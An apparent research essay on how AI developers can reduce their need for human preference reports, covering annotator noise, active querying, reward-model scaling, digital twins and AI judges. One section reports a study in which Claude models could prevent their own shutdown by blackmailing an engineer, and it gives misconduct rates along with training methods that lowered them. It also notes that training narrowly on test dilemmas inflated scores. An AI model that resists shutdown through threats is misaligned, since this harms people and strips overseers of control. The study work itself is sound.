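A developer with fewer honest reports has to learn more from each one. Clearer, better-chosen questions help. The developer can also use one person's answers to learn something about other people, and some old answers stay useful for years. How far the developer can reduce the number of reports depends on how much a single answer reveals to begin with.

### The information in one answer

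A choice between two poems answers one yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one bit of information. It carries less if the annotator sometimes clicks on the poem they like less. Let p be the probability that the click matches what the annotator actually prefers. The click then carries at most

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The binary entropy, H(p), measures the uncertainty that remains after the click. It is 0 for an annotator who never makes a mistake and 1 for an annotator who picks either poem with equal probability. A click provides the maximum information only if the developer had no idea beforehand which poem would win.

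Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of p, which nobody observes directly. Two equally accurate annotators who make independent errors agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 63% of the time, as Anthropic's researchers and annotators did, p is about 0.755 and each answer carries about 0.20 bits. If they agree 82% of the time, p is 0.9 and each answer carries 0.53 bits. Clarifying the question enough to raise agreement from 63% to 82% would therefore provide as much information as collecting 2.7 times as many answers. It would usually cost less too, because the instructions only need to be rewritten once, while the developer pays for every extra answer.

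The figure of 2.7 is an ideal for answers spread over many different questions. Asking several annotators the same question is less efficient, because matching one annotator who is right 90% of the time takes a majority vote of five who are each right 75.5% of the time.

This calculation counts every disagreement as an error, including differences in taste, so it underestimates how informative answers are on matters of taste. For those questions, a better test of new instructions is whether they make each person's own answers more consistent.

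### Errors that more answers don't remove

Consistent answers can still be wrong in the same direction. Suppose people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100. Individual ratings typically vary by s = 20 points, and the wording of the request pushes everyone's rating up by b = 5 points. The mean squared error of an average of n ratings is

b² + s²/n.

| Ratings | Squared error from bias | Squared error from noise | Typical total error |
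|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 400 | 20.6 points |
| 16 | 25 | 25 | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 25 | 4 | 5.4 points |
| 10,000 | 25 | 0.04 | 5.0 points |

After 16 ratings, bias accounts for half of the squared error, and collecting more ratings cannot bring the typical error below 5 points. Quadrupling the ratings to 64 would reduce the total squared error from 50 to 31.25. Halving the bias while keeping the 16 ratings would give the same reduction.

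A bias of 5 points is not extreme. The two versions of the nuclear reactor request had average ratings 15 points apart, so if the versions were equivalent, at least one average was off by 7.5 points or more.

Developers can't detect a shared bias from the spread of people's answers, because every answer contains it. Rewording the question or swapping the order can reveal some biases, but a shared liking for flattery is harder to correct, because people who prefer a flattering response may be reporting their preference accurately.

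### Choosing which comparisons to ask about

Active querying means using what a model has already learned to decide what to ask next. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if one answer would win with probability P, the information a comparison gives about the gap between the two scores is

P(1 − P).

This quantity, called Fisher information, can rank possible questions, though it isn't measured in bits. It is 0.25 for an even matchup, 0.20 when one answer would win 73% of the time, and 0.048 when one would win 95% of the time. One even matchup therefore provides slightly more information about the gap than five comparisons with a 95% favorite. A developer who trusts the formula should ask people to compare answers that are about equally likely to win.

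But people seem least consistent about close calls. In the three-day repeat test, they stuck to slight preferences less often than to strong ones. The formula already allows for people splitting their choices in an even matchup, but it assumes that the split reflects how much they like each answer. If half of the choices in close calls were made at random by people with no opinion, the information in each choice would fall from 0.25 to about 0.06. The developer would then learn more from comparisons with an 88% favorite, which carry 0.106 if people answer them carefully.

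A question about a close call can also be wasted if the model already predicts that people will be split. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* by training 100 small networks to predict each choice and asking about the pair of responses on which their predictions varied most. If all 100 networks give the first response a 50% chance of being chosen, another answer would not help show which network is right. If half of them predict 90% and half predict 10%, one answer gives 0.53 bits of information about which half is right. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most useful was "positive" and "Neutral."

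This method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Active querying explains only part of the saving, because the method also updated the chatbot after every 64 choices, while ordinary RLHF collected all its comparisons on answers from the original chatbot. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but they got that figure by extending a fitted curve well beyond their data. The choices also came from a large reward model trained on human feedback, so they lacked the errors people make when they get bored or misread the question.

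*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active querying. The study trained models with up to 7 billion parameters, using preferences from AI judges. Its selection method found prompts where the model was uncertain what to write, then picked the pairs with the widest gap in the model's own implied scores. This did no better overall than picking pairs at random and took about 20 times as long per round. It helped one fragile model, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs. The study tested only one selection method, so better ones might still save labels.

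Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared several selection methods on answers from 30 models, with an AI judge supplying the labels. The best choice of pairs depended on what the developer wanted to train:

| How the pairs were chosen | Gain from direct training | Gain for a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Highest uncertainty | 0.016 | 0.297 |
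| Two answers likely to be strong | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Widest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Large model against small model, with no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The gains come from different tests, so only figures in the same column are comparable. Training directly on 5,000 to 10,000 wide-gap comparison pairs worked better than training on 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 well-chosen pairs to perform as well as they did with the full dataset.

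Wide-gap pairs can succeed despite the advice to ask about close calls, because that advice is meant for estimating the scores accurately. In direct training, a pair also serves as an example of what to write and what to avoid, and Melikidze and colleagues argue that a clear contrast makes a better example. Also, most of their tests measured whether the model was accurate or followed instructions, not whether people liked its answers.

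The method in the last row assumed that a model with 32 billion parameters wrote a better answer than one with 0.6 billion. It had the highest average gain from direct training, without anyone comparing the answers. Developers can often guess the winner of a lopsided comparison, so they can save human reports for comparisons where they can't.

For matters of taste, the most useful question is one that splits the population evenly but that each person answers consistently. If half of all users nearly always prefer funny poems and half nearly always prefer solemn ones, a developer can learn a lot about a user's taste from a single choice between the two. A choice between two almost identical funny poems might also split the population evenly, but it would reveal very little. A developer can tell these cases apart by asking some people the same question twice.

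Developers can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that pick the annotators whose answers should be most useful for learning the reward. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* points out that this choice involves values. In its example, an AI assistant learns from reviewers at a large conference. Asking productive reviewers more often, or asking wherever the model is most uncertain, is efficient but leaves reviewers unequally represented.

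None of the three active querying experiments collected new human choices, so it is uncertain how much the method reduces the number of human labels needed. A tenfold reduction looks possible when the judge is consistent. I expect a smaller reduction with human judges, particularly on questions of taste.

### Reward models trained on less data

In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested how reward models fail, using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly. As they selected more aggressively, the large model's scores for those answers rose at first and then fell. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. More data helped after that, but they found no simple rule for how much.

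Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a rule. They treat the quality of possible answers as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't help a developer find anything better than the best of 2M draws. If all of those answers are relevant to a new request, the average gain in quality is at most

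σ √(2 ln(1 + 2M)).

This ceiling rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. It is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons, 4.7σ for 30,000 and 5.2σ for 300,000, so cutting the number by 90%, from 300,000 to 30,000, lowers the ceiling by only 9%. The loss is larger if few of the compared answers are relevant to the new request.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The gains followed the predicted curve closely, although a plain logarithm fit the smallest models almost as well. The same pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

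Their theory also implies that a developer with less data should train less aggressively. The distance the chatbot moves from its starting point should grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With 3,000 comparisons instead of 300,000, the formula allows about two-thirds as much movement, so the developer would need a larger β in the RLHF penalty. Moving the chatbot further would mostly exploit the reward model's mistakes.

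These results make a smaller supply of reports look manageable, but they come from a single artificial judge with fixed preferences, and a third of the training prompts were about coding. *WorldPM* (2025) describes reward models trained on up to 15 million preference pairs from public forums. With more data or larger models, they got better at spotting deceptive answers and at questions with well-defined answers, but they showed no such trend on subjective preferences. One plausible explanation is that people's tastes conflict, so pooling more data only gives a more precise average. The forum data still helped reward models that were later trained on human datasets as small as 7,000 comparisons, which suggests that developers can start with existing forum votes and collect fewer new comparisons.

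### Interviews that adapt to the person

An interviewer can learn about one person faster by choosing each question in light of the earlier answers. Someone who has just said that they hate horror films needn't rate ten of them. In *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*, Branwen proposes a way to train a language model to interview people like this:

1. Train the model on a large collection of personality tests, with a label for each respondent, so that it learns to predict people's answers.
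2. For each respondent, search for the questions whose answers most quickly reveal who is answering.
3. Train the model on these short, efficient interviews.
4. Have the model simulate new people, ask them questions that no existing test contains, and repeat the search.

Picking out one person among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, which requires at least 50 yes-or-no answers at 0.20 bits each, or 19 at 0.53. Branwen reports no experiment. The interviewer could also learn the model's misconceptions about people from the simulated people in the last step.

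Several groups have tested simpler versions. *VISTA* (2026) describes a system that estimates how much each remaining survey question would help predict the target answers, and asks the most helpful one. It stops when the best remaining question's estimated value falls below a set fraction of the best question's value at the start, so some people answer fewer questions than others. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, remove answers one at a time from a complete user profile, then train a model to ask the questions that would recover them.

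*BED-LLM* (2025) reports that choosing questions by how much information their answers were expected to provide led to better film recommendations than either telling a model to ask questions or choosing the question with the least predictable answer. Unpredictability alone is a poor guide because the result of a coin toss is unpredictable but reveals nothing about a person's taste in films. In *GUIDE*, Tiwari (2026) found that a similar method improved investment recommendations after only a few questions.

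The film fans and investors in these two experiments were simulated. The film fans answered from a written description of their tastes, so their preferences were settled before the interview. A real person may form a preference during the interview, and an early question about risk could change how an investor answers later ones. A developer could check for this by asking the same questions in a different order, though the extra questions would reduce the savings.

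### What different people's tastes have in common

Learning a separate reward model for every user would take far too many answers. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a cheaper method, which learns a few scoring functions from everyone's data and then finds the mix that suits each person:

score for person i = w_i1 f_1 + w_i2 f_2 + … + w_iJ f_J

The functions f are the same for everyone, and only the weights w vary from person to person. Suppose one function measures how playful a poem is and another how formal it is. The looser goldfish poem scores 0.8 for playfulness and 0.1 for formality, while the rhymed one scores 0.3 and 0.6. Someone with weights of 2 and 0 gives the looser poem a one-point lead and would choose it 73% of the time. Someone with weights of 0 and 2 would choose the rhymed poem just as often. In practice the system learns the functions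 from data, so they may not match any quality we have a name for.

With 40 answers per person from PRISM, using more than six functions brought little further improvement. That seems reasonable, because 40 answers at 0.20 bits each carry at most 8 bits, or about 1.3 bits for each of six weights, which is enough to tell roughly whether a weight is high or low.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on real people in *PRISM-X*. They trained one chatbot on everyone's PRISM ratings together and another that also learned a personal mix of shared components for each participant. Then 530 of the original participants talked to both without knowing which was which. They also talked to an untuned chatbot and one given a written description of them. Participants preferred the two trained chatbots to the others, but the personalized one was only marginally better than the one trained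 on pooled ratings.

The small difference may mean that people mostly want the same things from a chatbot. It may also reflect a lack of data, since PRISM collected only about 46 ratings per person. Both trained chatbots were wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. Pooling ratings reduced the noise but kept tastes that may not serve people well in the long run, and training amplified those tastes.

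### Leaving preferences until the decision

Developers can also save reports by keeping some preferences out of training. Consider a filter that withholds chatbot replies likely to upset the user. A developer could train it to treat some mistakes as worse than others, in whatever proportion people say they want. Alternatively, the developer could train it only to estimate the probability that a reply will upset someone, and choose a cutoff afterwards. The best cutoff is

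cost of withholding a harmless reply / (that cost + cost of showing an upsetting one).

If people say that showing an upsetting reply is four times as bad as withholding a harmless one, the filter should withhold any reply with at least a 20% chance of upsetting the user. If they later say it is nine times as bad, the cutoff drops to 10%. The developer has to ask people for the new ratio but doesn't have to retrain the filter.

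Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves that this separation is at least as good as building the preferences into training, whatever the costs of each mistake, under four main conditions:

- Learning finer distinctions has a cost, such as more data or computing, and training balances that cost against accuracy.
- Building in preferences weakens the incentive to learn those distinctions.
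- The two methods produce comparable predictions, so that one set is a blurred version of the other.
- Whoever makes the decision can apply the right cutoff without effort.

Under the first three conditions, building in preferences blurs the predictions, and no later choice of cutoff can restore the lost detail. The second condition doesn't always hold. For one common way of weighting mistakes, Gans shows it is guaranteed to hold only if neither weight is above 1. The main proof also covers only yes-or-no outcomes.

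The fourth condition often fails with people. Gans cites radiologists who overrode accurate AI probabilities with their own worse judgments. Building in preferences can then be better, because it leaves the user with less to interpret. It is better when the attention saved is worth more than the information lost. If the blurred predictions reduce the value of each decision by 2 points and save the user half a bit of information to process, building in preferences is better when attention is worth more than 4 points per bit. Gans notes that a simpler display, such as a few risk levels, might save the same attention without blurring the predictions.

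RLHF builds preferences into the chatbot. Gans finds that this helps when the goal is stable and the reward model measures it correctly. If goals vary, strong training towards one can leave people with other goals worse off. A chatbot trained hard to write funny poems may never produce the solemn poem that a grieving user would have picked from a wider selection. However, the alternative in Gans's proof is idealized because it always finds the best available answer for each person. A real system would have to generate many candidates and know what that person wanted.

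Separation therefore reduces how often developers need new reports, but someone still has to supply the preferences. The filter also needs experience reports to learn which replies upset people, and those reports remain useful when people change their minds about how cautious it should be.

### How long old reports stay useful

A stored report can go out of date as the person's preferences change. Suppose an answer was 90% accurate when the developer collected it, and one in ten preferences has since reversed. The old answer now matches the person's preference 82% of the time, and its information falls from 0.53 bits to 0.32. That is still 60% of the information in a fresh answer, and the developer already has it. But if most people's tastes have moved in the same direction, the old answers share a bias that using more of them won't remove.

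A report can also go out of date because the options change. The PRISM ratings compared replies from 2023 models, which had instructions to stay under 50 words. A person's choice between two clumsy short replies is weak evidence of which of two polished long ones they would prefer, even if their taste hasn't changed.

Kirk and colleagues provide the best available evidence that old reports keep some of their value. Two years after giving their ratings, participants still preferred chatbots trained on those ratings to the untuned one. Since the chatbot trained on pooled ratings did almost as well as the personalized one, this mainly shows that widely shared preferences lasted, and leaves open whether individual tastes did.

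*PEARL* (2026) describes a method for forgetting only the affected part of a person's reports when one of their preferences changes, so developers can keep the rest. Its tests used artificial reversals of preferences in the PRISM data, so they don't measure how quickly real preferences change.

A developer could measure how far preference reports go out of date by asking a few hundred people some of their old questions again. The developer would also need to know how often people change their answers after only a few days. If people repeated 68% of their choices after three days and 62% after two years, the age of the reports would account for only six percentage points of the inconsistency, and replacing the old reports with new ones would gain little.

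## Replacing reports with AI judgments and predictions

Even a stored answer took someone time to give. A developer who wants to stop asking people can have an AI judge responses by written rules or predict what people would say. Both methods still require some human input, though sometimes very little.

### Judging by written principles

Anthropic's researchers published the best-known form of AI feedback, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Their model wrote a reply to a harmful request, criticized the reply against a principle from a short list (the constitution), and rewrote it. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten replies. The new model then wrote two replies to each prompt, and an AI judge estimated the probability that the first fit a principle better. The researchers trained a reward model on these probabilities instead of annotators' choices, then applied reinforcement learning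 as in RLHF. The AI judged only harmlessness, and people still compared replies for helpfulness.

A single label from an AI judge can include a confidence level, such as 73%, whereas a developer would need dozens of human annotators to learn that people split 73 to 27. But the AI's confidence level reflects uncertainty about how to apply a principle, which may have little to do with how people would split.

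People also have to write the principles. Anthropic's researchers wrote the first 16 themselves and described their choices as fairly ad hoc. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them. The participants cast more than 38,000 votes, and roughly half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's. In 2025 OpenAI had a similar number of people rank chatbot answers, compared their rankings with its rulebook, the Model Spec, and revised the rulebook in some places where the two differed. Company staff still decide what goes into these documents.

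A vote on a principle is also a preference report. It has much more influence than a choice between two poems, because one principle can govern millions of AI judgments, but it is vaguer. Nearly everyone would vote for a chatbot that is honest and kind, but the AI judge decides how to weigh honesty against kindness when a student who has failed an exam asks whether to drop the course.

Recent tests suggest that AI judges agree with people most on questions with a fairly definite answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader nearly always matched people when judging whether an answer validated the user. Baig and colleagues' model agreed with experts about research proposals much less often than another expert probably would. In 2025, Lester Miranda and colleagues reported that a mixture of human and AI labels trained better reward models than either alone. Human labels helped most on prompts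 that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

An AI's judgments can also agree with people often and still leave out minority preferences. Suppose people split 73 to 27 on every pair of poems. Two randomly chosen people then agree 0.73² + 0.27² = 61% of the time. An AI that always picks the majority's favorite agrees with a random person 73% of the time, so it seems to represent people better than another person would. But a reward model trained on the AI's labels would get no information about the 27% who disagree.

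### Teaching a model the reasons

Principles can also enter training without anyone comparing two answers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could, for example, prevent its own shutdown by threatening to reveal an engineer's affair. They first generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the model behaved well. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the examples with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even worse. Most of the company's alignment data at the time came from ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, so human preferences about chats were apparently a poor guide to how an agent should act.

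Explanations helped much more. When the example answers reasoned about ethics instead of merely declining to misbehave, misconduct fell to about 3%. An even more efficient dataset gave the dilemma to a user, who asked the AI for advice. Claude did most of the work of producing it:

1. Divide Anthropic's constitution into sections.
2. Generate situations in which a user needs help with a hard problem, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
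3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the message and improve it.
5. Generate a reply, with extra instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the conversation beside the relevant section and rewrite the reply to fit it better.

Training on these conversations cut misconduct to about 1%, matching the result from the imitation dilemmas with 1/28 as much text. Leaving out the last step raised misconduct to 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

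Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on imitation dilemmas improved the model's score on the original dilemmas but not on separate audits of its behavior. That kind of training makes a test less informative without making the model much safer. The effects of training on the advice conversations and the documents carried over better to unfamiliar situations, and the improvement from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

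Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The earlier results are compatible with this, because they show only that some methods generalize better than others. Kutasov and colleagues also say that a score of zero on their dilemmas doesn't guarantee the same result in situations they didn't test.

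Claude produced the advice conversations without anyone having to compare two answers. People had written the constitution, chosen the dilemmas and decided that blackmail was a failure, which hardly anyone would dispute. Poems are harder because a model can't learn from a constitution whether a particular user would prefer rhyme, even if the constitution includes an instruction to respect users' tastes.

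### Predicting what people would say

A synthetic respondent is an AI model meant to answer as a particular person or group would. When developers build one from a single real person's data, they often call it a digital twin.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) built AI twins of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life story and views on current issues. The researchers then gave the transcript to a language model and told it to imitate that person. The people and their twins answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The people answered again two weeks later to measure how consistent they were, since a twin can hardly be expected to match a person's answers better than the person matches their own.

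The twins gave the person's own answer 69% of the time, and people repeated their answers 81% of the time, so the paper put the twins' accuracy at 85% of human consistency. That figure sounds better than it is. A later revision, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, includes a comparison with the most common answer to each question:

| Source of the prediction | Matches the person's answer |
|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% |
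| A twin given only demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A twin given the interview | 69.4% |
| A twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Always guessing the most common answer, without any information about the person, would reach 75% of human consistency. Demographic facts such as age, race and politics close only a twentieth of the gap between that guess and the person's own consistency, while the interview and surveys together close two-thirds of it. But some questions were easy for a system with a transcript, because the interviews contained the explicit answer to about one question in ten and evidence for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

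Twins have done much worse on unfamiliar questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions by comparing them with the same people in 19 new studies. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article or apply for a particular job. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged only 0.20. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, the full twins scored 0.748, twins given only demographic facts scored 0.746, a model given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

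The twins' averages were not much better. On a typical outcome, they differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, so a whole population of twins estimates that average about as well as a sample of eight to ten real people.

These results differ partly because Park and colleagues originally calculated correlations across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question. For example, nearly everyone cares more about clean drinking water than about free parking. A twin that predicts this ranking for everyone will match the pattern of each person's answers across the two questions, but it won't show who cares unusually strongly about parking. A developer who wants to know which users prefer the looser goldfish poem needs the correlation across people.

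Better models and training may narrow the gap. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites SOCRATES, a model trained on individual people's responses to experiments. It matched the distribution of answers in unfamiliar studies 26% better than the model it was built from. This is progress on predicting populations, which a model can do without correctly predicting each person's answer.

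Extra information about a person doesn't always improve predictions of their choices. In the revised paper, Park and colleagues' twins also played games in which people divided real money. None of the twins built from interviews or surveys predicted a person's choices better than the average choice did, and they favored maximizing earnings more than people did. Interviews may not reveal how generous people will be when giving costs them money.

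### Whom the predictions miss

Richer data made the twins fairer in some respects. With demographic facts alone, accuracy differed by 7.9 percentage points between the political groups that the twins matched best and worst. With interviews and surveys, the gap shrank to 5.2 points, the same as the gap in people's own consistency. The gap between education groups shrank from 6.9 points to 2.7. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and twins built from interviews alone had a wider racial gap than twins built from demographic facts. A developer would therefore have to check each group separately.

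The twins' answers also varied too little. Their spread was 70% of the real spread with demographic facts and 87% with the richer data. Suppose users rate a chatbot's advice from 0 to 100, and the ratings are roughly bell-shaped with an average of 64 and a standard deviation of 25. About 4% of users would rate it below 20. With the same average, that share would fall to about 2% if the spread were 87% as wide and to 0.6% if it were 70% as wide, so the twins could get the average right and still miss many of the very unhappy users.

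### Correcting predictions with a few real answers

A developer doesn't have to choose between trusting the predictions and ignoring them. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small number of real answers to measure how wrong the predictions are, then corrects for the error:

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) for the people asked

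Suppose an AI predicts how 10,000 users would rate a chatbot's career advice a month after getting it, and its predictions average 70. The developer then asks a random 200 of those users for their actual ratings, which average 6 points below the predictions for the same people. The corrected estimate is 70 − 6 = 64.

The correction can also make the estimate more precise. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25, the average of 200 ratings has a typical error of 25/√200, or 1.8 points. But the developer only needs to estimate the average gap between ratings and predictions. If those gaps have a standard deviation of 15, the typical error is 15/√200, or 1.1 points. To get that precision without any predictions, the developer would need

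200 × (25/15)² ≈ 556 people.

The 200 answers are therefore about as informative as 550 would be. The exact figure is slightly lower because the 10,000 users are also a sample.

The predictions help estimate the average rating only if they distinguish users who will rate above average from those who will rate below it. If someone shuffled all 10,000 predictions among the users, their average would still be 70, but they would no longer help. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) make this point in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* and test it on 12 behavioral studies. Their digital twins could reproduce average effects while providing little information about which people differed from the average. Newer models and richer personal data improved some results but did not reliably reduce the number of human answers needed.

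With the best weighting of the predictions, n real answers do the work of n/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between predictions and answers across people:

| Correlation | What 200 real answers are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.20, the average in Peng and colleagues' studies | 208 |
| 0.50 | 267 |
| 0.80, as in the career example | 556 |
| 0.95 | 2,051 |

Collecting a tenth as many real answers with no loss of precision would require a correlation of about 0.95 between predicted and real answers. People probably answer many questions too inconsistently for that. Krueger and Schkade found a correlation of 0.59 between people's ratings of their lives two weeks apart. If 59% of the variation in ratings is stable, a twin that predicted the stable part perfectly would make an estimate from 200 real answers about as precise as one from 490 without the twin.

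Weak predictions can even make the estimate less precise. If they correlate with the answers at 0.20 but vary as much as the answers do, the differences between predictions and answers have a standard deviation of about 32, compared with 25 for the answers themselves. 200 answers combined with these predictions then give only as much precision as 125 answers alone. The developer can fix this by shrinking the predictions, in this case to a fifth of their size, but has to estimate the right amount of shrinkage from the same few answers. Wang and colleagues found that small samples often failed to produce a stable gain.

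The correction also applies only to the population that supplied the real answers, and only to its average. If the 200 people are those who chose to press a feedback button, the 6-point correction applies only to people who press it. Suppose also that the predictions are 2 points too high for 90% of users but 42 points too high for the other 10%, perhaps because the advice assumes savings that they don't have. The average error is still 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 42 = 6 points, and 64 is the right overall average. But subtracting 6 points from everyone's prediction would leave the predictions for the 10% 36 points too high. About 20 of the 200 people would belong to that group, enough to reveal a 42-point error if the developer checks the group separately, but a group that makes up 1% of users would supply only about two answers.

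### Models that act for one person

A chatbot's developers mostly need to know about populations, but someone who wants an AI to handle their own affairs needs it to know about them individually, and can correct it directly. In *Guardian Angels* (2025), Branwen complains that RLHF doesn't learn any individual's preferences, because developers dismiss disagreement between people as noise. He proposes a model that imitates one user's personality, values and preferences, and keeps updating itself as it works. The user would decide what is worth doing, and many copies of the model would do it.

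A model that imitates a user would need to learn from more than the user's old emails. After one mistake, it can end up in a situation the user never faced, where it has nothing to imitate and makes more mistakes. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps. With a 1% error rate and a 100-step task, that is 0.01 × 100² = 100, or a mistake at every step. Stéphane Ross and colleagues showed in 2011 that if the expert says what to do in the situations the imitator actually reaches, the number of mistakes can grow only in proportion to the number of steps. In this example, that would be about one mistake, ignoring constants. Branwen relies on this result and wants the model to ask the user for corrections when they would be most informative.

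This proposal needs fewer human reports than RLHF, but it always needs some. That supply could fail if the person giving the corrections becomes unreliable. Branwen describes a great-aunt who had received so many scam calls that she no longer trusted herself on the phone and let her daughter screen everyone. He wants a Guardian Angel to do the same screening for people who can't keep up with AI-written scams. But someone who can't recognize a scam may also fail to notice when the model has misunderstood them, and if the model writes most of their messages, later versions will learn partly from text the model wrote. Branwen doesn't expect such models to solve the larger problems of AI alignment.

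In medicine, the person whose preferences are being predicted sometimes can't correct the prediction. When an unconscious patient has left no instructions, a relative usually has to guess what they would have wanted. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other surrogates guessed correctly 68% of the time. In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use surveys to estimate what treatment a patient would choose, given facts such as their age and sex. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues suggested a personalized version that would use a language model trained on the patient's writing and past decisions.

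Critics object that a prediction based on statistics about similar people, even an accurate one, doesn't draw on the patient's own reasons. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compared the original proposal to convicting someone purely because most people like them are guilty. Defenders answer that a relative's guess also relies on generalizations and on the relative's own wishes, and that respecting patients includes giving them the treatment they would have chosen. Earp and colleagues' version partly meets the objection because it starts from what the patient wrote. It also creates a new problem, since a grieving family could take a plausible paragraph in the patient's voice as the patient speaking.

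Researchers can test a predictor of treatment choices only on people who are able to answer, and those people have to imagine being gravely ill. People often misjudge how long they would be unhappy after a misfortune, so a model could predict their answers perfectly and still choose badly for them once they were ill. The most useful human input is probably permission, because accuracy alone doesn't give a predictor any authority. Someone who is well can say whether they want a predictor to advise their family, make the decision, or not be used at all.

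### A shrinking supply, stage by stage

Suppose a developer holds a public vote of 1,000 people on its chatbot's principles, trains on 100,000 human comparisons, collects 5,000 more to test the chatbot before release, and a month later asks 200 users how well the chatbot's advice served them. The developer then cuts all these numbers by 90%. Later it stops asking people altogether, though its staff keep the old data and go on writing principles.

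A vote of 100 people instead of 1,000 still identifies principles that most of the public supports. The margin of error on an even split grows from 3 percentage points to 10, which is plain from the results. Readers can more easily overlook that a concern shared by 3% of the public now has about three voters instead of 30. With no vote, the staff can still write a coherent document, and they will notice if it makes the chatbot refuse harmless requests, but not if it omits a concern that none of them has. The AI judge will then mark answers that ignore that concern as fully compliant.

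The next stage, writing example answers, barely changes, because AI models already write many of them. Programs catch broken code and AI judges catch many factual errors, but it is harder to notice when the model's range of styles narrows. Branwen complains that chatbots asked for a poem tend to produce a safe, conventional one, often in rhyme. If the model stops writing looser poems, annotators can't choose them, and the comparison data will look as if nobody wanted them.

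Training the reward model on 10,000 comparisons instead of 100,000 should lower the ceiling on improvement by only about 10%, according to Aouad and colleagues' formula, provided that the developer also trains less aggressively. The reward model should still learn shared preferences, such as a liking for clear answers. But a group that makes up 2% of annotators would supply only 200 comparisons instead of 2,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's reward models were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so a separate model of that group's tastes would no longer be realistic.

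Without new human comparisons, an AI judge supplies the labels. The developer can still check the judge against old human choices, and a sharp fall in agreement would be a warning. But the old choices can't show whether people's tastes have since changed, or how people would compare kinds of answers that didn't exist then. Reinforcement learning, which already runs without people, will raise the reward model's score whether or not the answers improve. If the judge and the chatbot are both biased toward confident prose, all the scores will rise together.

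The cut does more damage to testing before release. Suppose people prefer the old chatbot to the new one by 53% to 47%. With 5,000 comparisons, the new chatbot's 3-point shortfall from an even split is more than four times the typical sampling error, so the developer can be confident that the new version is worse. With 500, the shortfall is only 1.3 times the typical error and could easily be due to chance. The developer may then find no significant difference and release the worse chatbot.

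Automated tests can work without people once someone has defined the failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimized for. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results. So fixing a failure may not require people either. But Chen and colleagues chose problems with public benchmarks, and someone had to recognize each problem before anyone could build a benchmark for it. Expert testers gave the warning that OpenAI overlooked before its flattering update to GPT-4o, and a developer with no human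 testers would not have received it.

After release, the developer in this example combines its follow-up answers with AI predictions, as in the career example. If the predictions themselves have a standard deviation of 20, the results look like this:

| Real answers | Estimated average rating | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 64 | ±2.1 |
| 20 | Around 64 | ±6.6 |
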